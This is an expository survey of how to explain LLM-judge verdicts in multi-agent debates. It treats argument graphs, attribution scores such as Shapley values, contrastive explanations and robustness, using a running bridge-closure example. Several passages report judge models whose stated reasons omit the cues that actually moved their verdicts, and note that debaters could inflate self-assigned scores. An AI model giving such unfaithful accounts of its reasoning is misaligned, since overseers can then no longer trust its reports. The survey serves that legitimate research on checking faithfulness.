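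These questions had no correct answer, and the models all had the same information. Debaters may have more influence when they know different things. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three agents a false passage. The group adopted that agent's wrong answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. This is partly because their consensus rule makes the last speaker's answer the group's answer. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other peer they disagreed with. Explaining such a verdict requires knowing the speaking order and the decision rule as well as the arguments.

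The order of speakers can also affect a separate judge's decisions. In the essay-scoring system *MADRAG* (2026), the judge's scores were more accurate when the transcript began with the advocate than when it began with the sceptic, and a second round of debate made them much less accurate.

### Whether judges' reasons are faithful

Hundreds of reruns would be unnecessary if a judge could reliably report what decided its verdict. One way to test a judge's reports is to change something that should be irrelevant and see whether the judge mentions it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They labelled one text as new and the other as old, then swapped the labels. The swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual answers and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative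 writing, and neither model's explanations mentioned the dates in those tests. Two other models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations of factual answers, but the labels still influenced their choices.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026. A brief explanation also cannot list every influence, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention a hint the model received. It also notes that a model may repeat a hint without relying on it. Checking whether an explanation mentions an influence is therefore an imperfect test of faithfulness.

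Reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare two summaries under true, false or uninformative labels, and found that both the rankings and the explanations shifted towards the labels. They got more stable results by making the judge write notes with quotations for each criterion, then locking the notes before it scored and ranked the summaries. In a debate, the judge would assess each argument before choosing a winner.

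A more direct test changes the reason that the judge gave and checks whether the verdict changes. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied this test to legal decisions by replacing the statute or precedent that a model had named with an unrelated one. The seven open models they tested named the correct authority in at least 66.7% of their answers. But replacing it changed the verdict in at most 21.7% of cases on one benchmark, and in 30.0% to 76.7% on two others.

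This is strong evidence that the verdict often did not depend on the named authority, but weaker evidence that the model gave a false reason. The verdict may have been overdetermined, meaning that the facts of the case were enough to support it without the authority. A test on clinical trials partly avoids this problem. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) asked a model to list the changes that would make a rejected patient eligible, then altered the patient's record accordingly. The model reversed its decision in only 57.7% of cases. Since the model could list several changes, overdetermination does not easily explain the remaining cases, although some of the altered records may have contained errors.

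Sometimes a judge barely responds to the content it is supposed to assess. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge assessed 493 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. It gave the two answers opposite verdicts, as it should have, in only 37.7% of the pairs, though flawed answers or vague criteria may account for some of the failures. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that weaker judges check the debaters' claims less often, and that more of their checks are rationalisations or inventions. Explanations are therefore least reliable when they come from weaker judges, the ones debate was supposed to help most.

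The wording of the question to the judge makes a large difference. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of denied requests, where several reasons may stand in the way of approval. When researchers asked judge models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, the models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly, but these ratings were little better than chance at identifying the explanations that would have led to approval. One judge identified them almost perfectly when asked whether changing the stated facts would reverse the decision. Someone explaining the bridge verdict should therefore ask whether the bridge would still close without the point about the cables, not whether that point was a good reason. Even then, a sample of reruns is needed to check the judge's predictions.

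### What human readers understand

An accurate explanation may still be hard to follow. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) reports a user study of rules that summarise how a judge model decides. Participants found the rules significantly more useful than a baseline explanation, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally, and they struggled with the rules that described its behaviour most faithfully.

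That study did not compare graphs with transcripts. A direct comparison could give one group the bridge transcript and another the graph, then ask both what the verdict would have been without the point about the cables. The correct answer would have to come from the system that made the decision, by recomputing the graph if a formula decided or rerunning the judge if a judge decided from the text.

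## Whether the graph matches the debate

When a formula computes the verdict from an argument graph, deleting the point about the cables (A) shows how the system's verdict depends on that point. But if a judge decides from the text and someone draws the graph afterwards, the same deletion gives only a prediction of what the judge would decide without that point, and the prediction may be wrong.

### Computed verdicts and graphs drawn afterwards

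Computing a verdict from a graph doesn't explain why a model wrote the arguments in it. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which several language models with different goals interpret a past event and attack one another's interpretations. Grounded semantics then determines which interpretations survive. The same graph always gives the same result, but language models write the interpretations and attacks, and a different prompt could produce different ones. Sadowski and Chudziak call the reliability of these graphs the central open empirical problem.

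In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether a program or a language model draws the conclusion. The models first filled in an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist or a list of yes-or-no questions about a claim, and then gave a decision. In every task, the structure fully determined the correct decision. The researchers then edited the structure, asked for the decision again, and checked whether the model's decisions matched the structure both before and after the edit.

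On the fact-checking task, the decisions of twelve open models matched their own checklists in about 72% of cases, but passed both checks in only about 49%. The average gap was about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. When the models instead passed the structure to a program that computed the decision, the gap fell below 3 points in most of the combinations tested. Some of the original failures were therefore calculation errors. In others, the models seem to have bypassed the structure. For example, when predicting the output of a piece of code, the larger Qwen models apparently worked it out from the code instead of the edited record of its steps. A judge with access to both a graph and a transcript could likewise rely on the transcript instead of the graph.

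Some tools only appear to compute a verdict. In *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst can set aside a piece of evidence in an argument graph and see whether a claim still has support. A language model writes the new judgment, so the result comes from rerunning the model, not from a calculation.

A graph drawn after a debate should at least give the same verdict as the judge. *Latent Debate* (2025) builds argument graphs that are meant to imitate a language model's yes-or-no decisions. On average, the graphs were consistent with the model in 84.27% of cases with a simple pattern of edges, but only 47.80% with the densest pattern. Matching the verdict is a weak test, because two graphs can give the same verdict but differ in what would have changed it.

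### How many arguments a text contains

The first step in drawing a graph is to divide the text into arguments, and people do this very differently. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had language models argue both sides of 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Two research assistants then counted the separate arguments in 50 of these submissions. Their counts matched for only one submission, mainly because one assistant consistently defined an argument more broadly.

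The first author created a reference set by choosing between the two counts in each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5's counts correlated with this set at 0.547, where 1 would be perfect. The model also had to classify each submission's main argument as one of four types, and it matched the reference in half the cases. The assistants agreed only moderately on this task. Suttle and Lillis considered both labels reasonable in most of the disagreements they reviewed between the model and the reference.

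These choices affect explanations even when they don't change the verdict. The table shows three ways to divide the replies to the inspection objection (G) in the bridge debate. M, "close the bridge", has the same strength in all three, which is higher than N's 0.32.

| Division of the replies | M | Replies whose deletion reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection was unreliable (0.8) | 0.42 | The single reply |
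| The cables were skipped (0.6), the gauge was faulty (0.5) | 0.42 | The cables |
| The main cables were skipped (0.37), the side cables were skipped (0.37), the gauge was faulty (0.5) | 0.42 | None |

Whether a point was necessary can depend on how finely someone divided the text into nodes. An explanation should quote the passage behind each node so that readers can see what deleting it would remove.

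### Finding the attacks and supports

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can recover the edges of a graph. They took existing graphs of debates from DebatePedia, an online collection, and of the jury's arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. They removed the edges, listed the arguments in order and asked four models from 2024 to restore the attacks and supports. An edge counted as correct only if both arguments and the label were right. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of proposed edges that are correct with the share of real edges that the model found.

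On DebatePedia, where debates had 13 arguments on average, F1 rose from 0.31 without worked examples to 0.71 with three. On the longest act of the play, which has 39 arguments, the best F1 was 0.56. Models do better when they only have to classify a given pair of passages. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) cites an F1 of 0.747 for Llama 3 70B on such a task. Newer models may do better, but *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, still calls it an open question how closely models can reproduce human labels.

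In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on web pages where editors had paired each of 152 points with a counterpoint. The models scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly each argument on a page attacked each of the others. The editors' pairs averaged 0.756, and other attacks on the same points averaged 0.382. The models scored an editor's pair higher than another attack on the same point about 83% of the time.

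Yet the paired counterpoint was the strongest attacker of its point in only 23% of cases, and one of the five strongest in 67%. Other arguments on the page may also be good objections, so the remaining cases are not necessarily errors. Still, the figures suggest that models are better at recognising an attack than at identifying the most important one, which they would need to do to explain a decision by naming a single decisive reply.

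A missing edge is most misleading when it leaves the verdict unchanged. If a model leaves out A's attack on G, M falls to 0.30 and the verdict changes to keeping the bridge open, so anyone who knows the real decision can see that something is wrong. If the model leaves out the attack by the point about the gauge (B), M falls only to 0.34 and the bridge still closes. But in the labelled graph, A then appears necessary for M's acceptance, although B would have been enough to defend M.

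### Premises that nobody stated

If nobody at the meeting mentions the inspector's log, the graph may omit the premise that both replies share. An unstated premise can also determine which attacks exist. "It passed inspection" is a reason against closure if bridges that pass are safe, or if the town must follow the inspectors' finding until someone repeats the inspection. A and B undermine the argument on the first reading, but they may not undermine it on the second, because a flawed finding could still be binding. Someone who draws the graph has to choose a reading, and the transcript may not show which one the speaker meant.

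Suttle and Lillis, Sanayei and colleagues, and Misra and colleagues all worked with arguments that someone had written out, so their results do not measure how well models recover missing premises or how often people agree on them. The error rates for edges may understate how hard it is to draw a graph from an ordinary debate, where speakers leave much unsaid.

### Scoring the arguments

Base scores are hard to check because people disagree about how strong an argument is. Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of submissions, each pair arguing for the same side of the same case, and asked which was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, which is slightly better than chance. Agreement on single arguments might be higher, since each submission contained several.

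The language model judges also differed from the graduates. Both groups rated GPT-5.1's submissions highest, but the models consistently rated GPT-4o's the least persuasive, while neither graduate put them last. A model's scores may therefore reflect features that human experts do not consider important.

Some systems let the debaters score their own arguments. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, acknowledge that debaters would be tempted to inflate these scores if nothing checked them. They rely on cross-examination to correct this, since the other debaters can attack an exaggerated score.

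Small differences in scores can change an explanation. Suppose a second scorer swaps the two replies' values, giving A 0.5 and B 0.6. M stays at 0.42, but now deleting B reverses the decision and deleting A does not. Both sets of scores lead to closing the bridge, but they differ on which engineer's point was necessary. If experts rank two submissions in the same order only 56% of the time, an explanation that depends on such a ranking needs better support than one model's scores.

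### Agreement on single attacks and on whole debates

One response to these problems is to ask models for many small judgments and combine them with a formula. Misra and colleagues compared this method with *holistic* judging, in which a model reads a whole debate and ranks its arguments directly. They used 300 debates written by language models. In 50 of them, models wrote 40 arguments independently, and in the other 250, one model wrote 20 arguments in sequence, alternating sides.

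Six judge models first ranked the arguments directly. They then scored how strongly each argument attacked each of the others, and GRASP computed a strength for every argument from these scores:

```
strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)
```

Here *attack* is the sum of the incoming attack scores, each multiplied by the attacker's current strength. *Defence* is the corresponding sum for arguments that attack those attackers. The program recomputes all the strengths until they stop changing.

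Two judge models put about two thirds of all pairs of arguments in the same order when judging holistically, and 81% when using GRASP. The attack scores were fairly reproducible, with correlations between judges mostly from 0.55 to 0.95, whereas the judges' holistic rankings had average correlations of 0.43 and 0.38 in the two kinds of debate. Explaining GRASP's standard of strength to the holistic judges improved their agreement only slightly for the independent arguments and made it much worse in the sequential debates.

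Some of GRASP's advantage probably comes from combining dozens of scores into each strength, since errors in individual scores can cancel out. The final ranking also closely follows the total attack that each argument receives. Judges can therefore agree on a ranking and still have different graphs. In one debate, some judges gave at least a slight attack score to 95% or more of the pairs, and others to between 50% and 65%. An explanation such as "nobody attacked this argument" could be true in one judge's graph and false in another's, even if both judges gave the argument the same rank.

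GRASP's scores also did not match what people found convincing. Misra and colleagues used them to predict which side voters had found more convincing in 5,717 online debates, and were right 49.3% of the time. The correlation with the winning margin was −0.009. The researchers conclude that withstanding attacks and persuading people are different things. The evidence for this is limited, because an older text classifier built the graphs instead of the judge models, and other formulas applied to the same graphs also performed at chance. Poor graphs could therefore explain the result just as well as a real difference between withstanding attacks and persuading people. In either case, these scores cannot explain why voters preferred one side.

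A language model that judges a debate may not weigh arguments as a graph does either. Sanayei and colleagues asked language models to rank arguments from the text and compared the rankings with those that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from the original graphs. On DebatePedia, the average correlation ranged from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.46 with three worked examples. They gave every argument a base score of 0.5, but a model may reasonably find some arguments weaker from the start, which may explain part of the mismatch.

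The researchers also rearranged the arguments without changing the graph, which leaves every QuAD strength the same. For Llama 3 70B with three worked examples, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model's ranking therefore depended on the order of presentation, which the graph omits. Base scores cannot explain this result.

### Deleting an argument and never making it

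Even with a perfect graph, deleting a node can give a different outcome from holding the debate without that argument. If the first engineer had not mentioned the cables, another might have raised the same point less forcefully, with a base score of 0.4. M would then be 0.38 and the bridge would close. Or the defenders of the inspection, with one fewer criticism to answer, might have used the time to challenge the claim about the gauge with an argument of strength 0.4, in which case M would be 0.22 and the bridge would stay open. Deleting A from the graph gives 0.30, which is correct for the graph but need not match the result of any meeting that could have taken place.

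Effects through later steps can be large. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a language model that searches for documents over several turns before answering a question. They measured each document's usefulness in two ways. First, they gave a reader model only the document and the question and checked whether its answer improved. Second, they deleted the document from the search, reran everything that followed, and compared the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

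Over 23,322 observations, the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.026. Of the documents, 35.7% were useful in the rerun but not on their own. For instance, one question asked which party a governor of Hawaii belonged to. A passage that gave only the governor's name did not answer the question, but the model needed the name to search for the party. Similarly, a remark in a debate can matter mainly because of the reply it provokes.

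The comparison with argument graphs is loose, since deleting a node keeps the other arguments in place, while the reader model was given only one document. The study also covers only one small model, and the share fell to 27.2% under a different measure of a document's usefulness on its own. Still, the study shows that a test that leaves out later steps can miss much of an item's effect.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent rewrite everything after it. A graph cannot show how later replies would have changed in this way because it contains only the replies that people actually made. It could come closer if it also listed the arguments they were ready to make, but a transcript does not record those.

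### Predicting the verdict before changing the transcript

Whether a graph explains a judge's decision is a question that an experiment could answer:

1. Someone who does not know the verdict draws the graph from the transcript and fixes the base scores and the semantics.
2. For each message, and for some groups of messages, they compute and record what the graph predicts if it is missing.
3. They remove those messages and run the judge many times on each version, as well as on the full transcript.
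4. They compare the predictions with the results, and with the predictions of simpler methods.

To test the deletion of an argument, the researchers would have to remove every passage that repeats it. They would leave the rest of the transcript unchanged, because a deletion in the graph also leaves the other arguments in place.

Removing a message also changes the position of the others, so the experiment needs a control for order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small judge models on 100 pairs of answers. None changed a verdict when it saw the same input again, but when the two answers swapped places, the judges changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts. A judge that gives the same verdict in every repetition can therefore still react to a change unrelated to the arguments.

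The simplest rival prediction is that removing arguments never changes the verdict, and it can be hard to improve on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares verdicts on full debates with verdicts on the opening statements alone. They agreed on 99.2%, 94.1% and 96.3% of questions for three pairings of debaters and judges. But in the bridge graph the replies decide the outcome, because M has only 0.10 without them. A graph that often made replies decisive would be a poor model of these judges. A high success rate would also mean little unless the graph correctly identified the few removals that changed the verdict.

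Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, comes closest to this experiment. His method measures how a model's support for a decision changes when the model loses a message or sees only that message. It uses these measurements to work out whether the messages are redundant, so that any one is enough, or whether several are needed together. It then selects a group of messages to remove, and the model decides again without them.

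One test used recorded votes from a game in which players try to identify impostors. Where the method found redundant support, removing the single most necessary item left the vote unchanged in 99% of reruns, but removing the selected group left it unchanged in only 42%. In a meeting-scheduling task, agents had accepted a repeated false claim about someone's travel plans. The table shows how often they gave the false answer when asked again.

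| Removed from the conversation | False answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| Random messages, as many as in the selected group | 41% |
| The selected group | 2% |

In this second task, one model measured the messages' contributions, and the original agents, which ran on other models, gave the answers. The predictions therefore carried over from one model to another. These results are good evidence that overdetermination occurs in real transcripts and that one can predict which group of messages to remove.

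They do not show that an argument graph could make the same predictions. Chidichimo's method relies on a model's reactions to edited conversations, not on attacks and supports that someone identified by reading. Asking a model to predict its own reactions, instead of measuring them, is unreliable. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) asks models whether deleting a particular word would change what they write, and finds that they do not recognise the effect of some influential words. An argument graph would pass the test only if its attacks, supports and scores predicted the judge's reactions before anyone had measured them.

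## What makes an explanation complete

Even when an argument graph represents a debate correctly, an explanation based on it can leave things out. For example, "The bridge closes because the inspectors skipped the cables" omits the faulty gauge and how much the inspection objection weakened the proposal. Researchers use "complete" in at least four senses, and a method can meet one while failing the others.

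| Standard | Methods that meet it | Methods that can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome has an explanation | Actual causes, if the accepted topic argument has attackers and attacks nothing | But-for test, closest labellings |
| The explanation names every cause | A list of all the actual causes, by that definition only | Any single cause or sufficient set |
| The parts add up to the whole effect | Shapley values on graphs without cycles | Removal and gradient scores |
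| The search finds an explanation if there is one | Alfano and colleagues' program for closest labellings | Gradient descent for strength changes |

A guarantee that an explanation exists is of little use if trivial explanations count. Liu and colleagues' existence result avoids this problem because it concerns causes other than M's own acceptance.

No list of causes will satisfy everyone, because definitions of a cause conflict. The points about the cables (A) and the gauge (B) are one joint cause under Halpern's modified definition, while they are two separate causes under the NESS test. A method can at most return every cause that meets its own definition. Even then, the individual causes on the list are incomplete, because an actual cause must be minimal and so can't be enlarged to include every contributor.

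A search can also miss some explanations even when the ones it returns are reliable, as the strength change search of Kampik and colleagues sometimes does.

### Four ways to score an argument

Whether the parts add up is a question for graded graphs, where each argument can receive a score for its influence on the topic argument. Researchers call such scores attributions. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare four of them on graphs without cycles:

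- *Removal* is M's strength minus its strength after deleting the argument. ARGORA's "impact" is a score of this kind.
- *Intrinsic removal* first deletes every attack and support that the argument receives, and then measures the effect of deleting the argument. It shows what the argument would do if nobody had replied to it.
- The *gradient* is the rate at which M's strength changes when the argument's base score changes slightly.
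- The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. It adds the arguments to the graph one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes to M.

With n arguments besides M, the Shapley value of an argument x is a weighted sum over all sets S of the others:

```
Shapley(x) = Σ  |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  (M with S and x − M with S)
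```

In the bridge debate, M falls from 0.50 to 0.42, a change of −0.08. Under DF-QuAD, the four methods divide this change among A, B and the inspection objection (G) as follows.

| Method | A | B | G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Intrinsic removal | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| Shapley value | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.08 |

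The removal scores add up to the wrong total, and that total has the wrong sign. Each score is measured from the finished debate, in which the replies have already weakened G, so deleting G raises M by only 0.08. Yet the scores for those same replies count the repair of up to 0.40 in damage. Gradients are rates, so they are not meant to add up. A's gradient of 0.20 means that raising its base score by 0.01 would raise M by 0.002.

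The Shapley values do add up, and the calculation in the next table shows why. Each row starts with M alone and adds the three arguments in the order given.

| Order | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| A, G, B | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| B, A, G | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| B, G, A | 0.12 | 0 | −0.20 |
| G, A, B | 0.24 | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| G, B, A | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

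A reply contributes nothing until the objection is added, and it contributes most when it is the first reply. In every row, M goes from 0.50 to 0.42, so the contributions in each row sum to −0.08, and their averages must sum to −0.08 too. The same reasoning works for any graph without cycles in which M keeps its base score when it stands alone. Kampik and colleagues prove the result for five semantics, including DF-QuAD.

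But the town cannot tell from the Shapley values whether deleting an argument would reverse its decision. M is stronger than the proposal to keep the bridge open (N) by 0.10. Deleting A would lower M's strength by 0.12 and keep the bridge open, even though A's Shapley value is only 0.08, which is less than M's lead. The Shapley values also do not depend on N's strength, which helps determine which deletions reverse the decision.

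### What each score guarantees

Each method has a property that the others lack. The table gives Kampik and colleagues' results for three of the scores, which are the same under all five semantics.

| Property | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the whole change | No | No | Yes |
| The sign shows the effect of deleting the argument | Yes | No | No |
| The sign shows the effect of a small change in base score | No | Yes | No |

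No score can have both of the last two properties, because the two effects can point in opposite directions. Suppose again that someone calls the inspection records unreliable (R), which attacks G, A and B, and that R has a base score of 0.6. M is then 0.40. Deleting R would raise M to 0.42, so R's removal score is −0.02. But raising R's base score would also raise M, so its gradient is positive, at 0.11. Its Shapley value is also positive, at 0.02. The councillors would conclude from the removal score that doubts about the records hurt the case for closure, but from the gradient and Shapley value that they helped it.

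A method can give every argument a score of 0 even though the topic argument has lost strength. If two objections of strength 1 attack M, DF-QuAD reduces M from 0.50 to 0. Deleting one of them leaves M at 0, and so does a small change to either base score. Both objections therefore score 0 by removal and by gradient, but each has a Shapley value of −0.25.

The gradient avoids this problem under the quadratic energy and Euler-based semantics, which sum the attackers' strengths. Kampik and colleagues claim that removal does too, but under quadratic energy this holds if no base score is 0 and fails when some are. Suppose an objection X of strength 1 attacks M and also attacks two backup objections to M. The backups start at 0 and share a supporter of strength 1. X cancels that support, so the backups stay at 0 and X lowers M from 0.50 to 0.25. Without X, each backup would rise to 0.5, and together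 they would lower M to the same 0.25. Deleting the supporter or one backup also leaves M unchanged, so every argument has a removal score of 0. This is preemption in a graded graph, and the removal score fails here for the same reason that the but-for test fails in cases of preemption.

A removal score can also be too small to notice. In one of the paper's examples, a topic argument with a base score of 0.5 has up to twenty supporters of strength 1. Under quadratic energy, ten supporters raise the topic's strength to 0.995. Deleting one of the ten lowers that strength by only about 0.001, while each supporter's Shapley value is about 0.05. Someone who saw only the removal scores might think the supporters hardly mattered.

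### Giving credit to groups

Because A and B overlap, their separate removal scores understate their joint effect. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends all four scores to groups of arguments, such as all of one speaker's arguments. If M's strength has changed, there is always a group whose removal has an effect, because deleting every argument with a path to M undoes the whole change. This guarantee is of limited use, since the group may be the entire debate.

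The group version of the Shapley value treats a group as a single player. In the bridge debate, A and B together add 0 if they come before G and 0.32 if they come after it, so the pair gets the average, 0.16. Separately, they get 0.08 and 0.06, or 0.14 in total. An engineer who made both points would receive slightly more credit than two engineers combined who made one each, even though the arguments are the same.

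Grouping also affects the other arguments. G's value is −0.22 when A and B are separate players and −0.24 when they form one. By default, Naudot and colleagues treat every argument outside the group being scored as a separate player, so calculating the pair's score and then G's gives 0.16 and −0.22, which sum to −0.06 instead of −0.08. The values add up to the correct total only if they are all calculated with the same grouping. Anyone who publishes such scores for the speakers in a debate should therefore fix the groups first. This also reduces the computation, because a Shapley value for one of twenty separate arguments requires over 500,000 comparisons, while a value for one of five groups requires 16.

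Naudot and colleagues call a score *consistent* if two arguments that each weaken M also weaken it together, and they show that removal and Shapley scores violate this property under all five semantics. In a variant of the bridge debate, two remarks replace A and B, one that the inspection is out of date and the town should wait for a new one, and the other that a fuller inspection is due next week. Both remarks attack the old inspection result and also attack closing the bridge now. If each has a base score of 0.4, M ends at 0.13. Deleting either remark raises M to 0.16, so each one counts against closure, but deleting both lowers M to 0.10, so together they count in its favour. This is because nothing else attacks the old inspection result, which is an objection to closure, and one remark alone provides much of the weakening that both provide.

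The group version of the gradient is the largest gradient in the group. It satisfies consistency but can hide disagreement within a group. The paper shows this with a second example, in which a graph combines four aspects of a review into a recommendation on a scientific paper. The recommendation starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.495, just on the side of rejection.

| Aspect | Removal | Shapley value | Largest gradient |
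|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.120 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| Impact | −0.075 | −0.163 | −0.150 |
| Novelty and impact together | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.200 |

Judgments of novelty and impact can be subjective, so an editor may want to know how the paper would fare without them. The removal score shows that the recommendation would fall to 0.45. The largest gradient instead shows that a small improvement would help most in novelty. Its score of 0.200 for the pair does not show that impact counted against the paper.

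### Why one claim beat another

The scores so far concern one claim's strength. To compare two claims, Yin and colleagues define contrastive attributions by subtracting an argument's score for one claim from its score for the other. The scores can be based on removal, gradients or Shapley values, and the choice determines which guarantees carry over.

Two of the requirements that Yin and colleagues set are easy to accept. An argument's score for M over N should be the negative of its score for N over M, and it should equal the argument's score for M over a third claim plus its score for that claim over N. They prove that subtraction is the only way to combine two ordinary scores that meets both requirements and returns the ordinary score when an argument affects only one of the claims. The second requirement also reduces the calculations needed to compare twenty claims with one another from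 190 per argument to 19.

The contrastive Shapley values explain how the gap between two claims' final scores differs from the gap between their base scores. If the two claims can affect each other, the total needs an extra term for that influence, but in the bridge debate they cannot. M's base score exceeds N's by 0.18, the arguments reduce that lead by 0.08, and M wins by 0.10. The town is therefore closing the bridge because closure started with a higher base score, even though the debate on balance weakened the case for it. A list of the arguments for closure would not show this.

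Contrast makes more difference when arguments affect both claims. In Yin and colleagues' first example, a system classifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. The paper explains each contrast by a single distinguishing feature, with stripes separating a zebra from a horse and eating plants separating it from a tiger. Under the DF-QuAD formula, however, the shared feature still has a small effect. In the comparison with a horse, stripes have a contrastive Shapley value of 0.44 and eating plants has −0.06. Although both animals eat plants, that fact raises the horse's strength more than the zebra's, because stripes have already raised the zebra's.

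In a medical example, an argument strongly affects the choice between two treatments while barely affecting the strength of the winning one. The graph links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments, and it gives antiviral therapy a strength of 0.36 and antibiotics 0.24. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the strength of antivirals but strongly supports antibiotics, so among the symptoms it counts most heavily against choosing antivirals over antibiotics. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so it has almost no effect on the comparison.

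Yin and colleagues also tested whether contrast can expose a bias they had planted. They altered the labels in a dataset of criminal defendants so that a small neural network learned to rate African-American defendants as riskier, and then represented the network as an argument graph. For one defendant rated as medium risk, race had the smallest gradient score of eight features, but the largest when the scores compared medium with low risk. Across 141 similar cases, contrast raised race's average rank from 5.16 to 2.62. The researchers had selected cases in which changing the defendant's race alone would change the rating from medium to low, so the test shows that contrast helps to reveal a real influence, but not how often contrastive scores would wrongly suggest one.

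### Completeness and length

An explanation that includes everything may be too long to use, while a minimal one leaves out arguments that contributed. The set {A} is sufficient to defend closure in the labelled graph, but it omits the contribution of the engineer who criticised the gauge. The Shapley values include everyone's contribution, but a debate with sixty arguments would produce up to sixty values, many close to 0.

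The length of an explanation can depend more on the choice of method than on the amount of information. Suppose M faces ten objections and each has two replies that nobody disputes. A minimal defence contains one reply to each objection, so there are 1,024 minimal defences. But M falls if both replies to any one objection fail, so the only joint causes made up of replies are ten pairs, one for each objection. These pairs contain the same information as the 1,024 defences, because a set of replies defends M exactly when it includes at least one from each pair. If M instead faces a single objection with ten replies, the defences are more convenient, because each of the ten contains just one reply, while the only joint cause contains all ten replies.

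There is less evidence about which explanations readers can use than about the explanations' mathematical properties. Yin and colleagues cite research in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this rather than that?". They argue that contrastive explanations are therefore simpler and less demanding, but leave it to future user studies to test whether they improve understanding. The user study of rules that summarise a judge model suggests that fuller explanations may be harder to follow, but this may not apply to argument graphs, which the study did not test.

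For the bridge, a short answer could be that the town would have kept it open without the point about the cables, but would still have closed it without the point about the gauge. A councillor who wants more could then see a table of M's strength for all eight combinations of A, B and G. From that table, the councillor can answer every question about deleting these arguments, including those that can't be answered from the Shapley values. The table doubles in length with each further argument, so in a larger debate someone has to choose which questions to answer first.

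## How robust a verdict is

The town closes the bridge by 0.42 to 0.32, but these scores do not measure how secure the decision is. It might change if some of the arguments were missing, the base scores turned out to be wrong, another formula were used, or someone added a new argument. A verdict can survive every change of one kind and still be reversed by a small change of another kind.

### Removing arguments

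Jin and colleagues test ARGORA's winner by deleting one edge at a time, either in the winner's tree or in a rival claim's. A deletion affects only one tree, so the program recomputes that tree and compares its root with the others. A deletion is *winner-critical* if a different claim then wins. If several deletions are winner-critical, the program can report the one that changes the strengths least.

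In the bridge debate, the only winner-critical deletion is removing the attack by the point about the cables (A) on the inspection objection (G). A debate with the same final strengths could have different winner-critical deletions. Suppose the proposal to keep the bridge open (N) had a base score of 0.5 and faced an objection of strength 0.36. N would still end at 0.32, but deleting the objection would raise it to 0.5 and reverse the decision.

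Jin and colleagues take the absence of any winner-critical deletion as evidence that the decision is robust. The decision is then robust to the loss of any single edge, but an overdetermined verdict also passes this test. If N had 0.28, for example, closing the bridge (M) would still win without A or without the gauge point (B), but not if both were removed.

Jin and colleagues also measure robustness by the winner's lead over its closest rival. In their example, a claim scoring 0.71 beats three others scoring 0.69, 0.68 and 0.52, and they call this victory fragile. But a verdict with a small lead is not always sensitive to deletions. If two claims scored 0.42 and 0.41 and nobody had argued for or against either, no deletion could reverse their order, although a slight change in a base score could.

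A better measure of sensitivity to deletions is the size of the smallest *reversing set*, a group of arguments whose joint deletion changes the winner. This size is one in the original bridge debate and two if N has 0.28. It was three for the radiotherapy score in ArgEval, which stayed above 0.5 until three supports were deleted.

Checking every group quickly becomes expensive, so Jin and colleagues consider only single edges in the search behind ARGORA's overrides.

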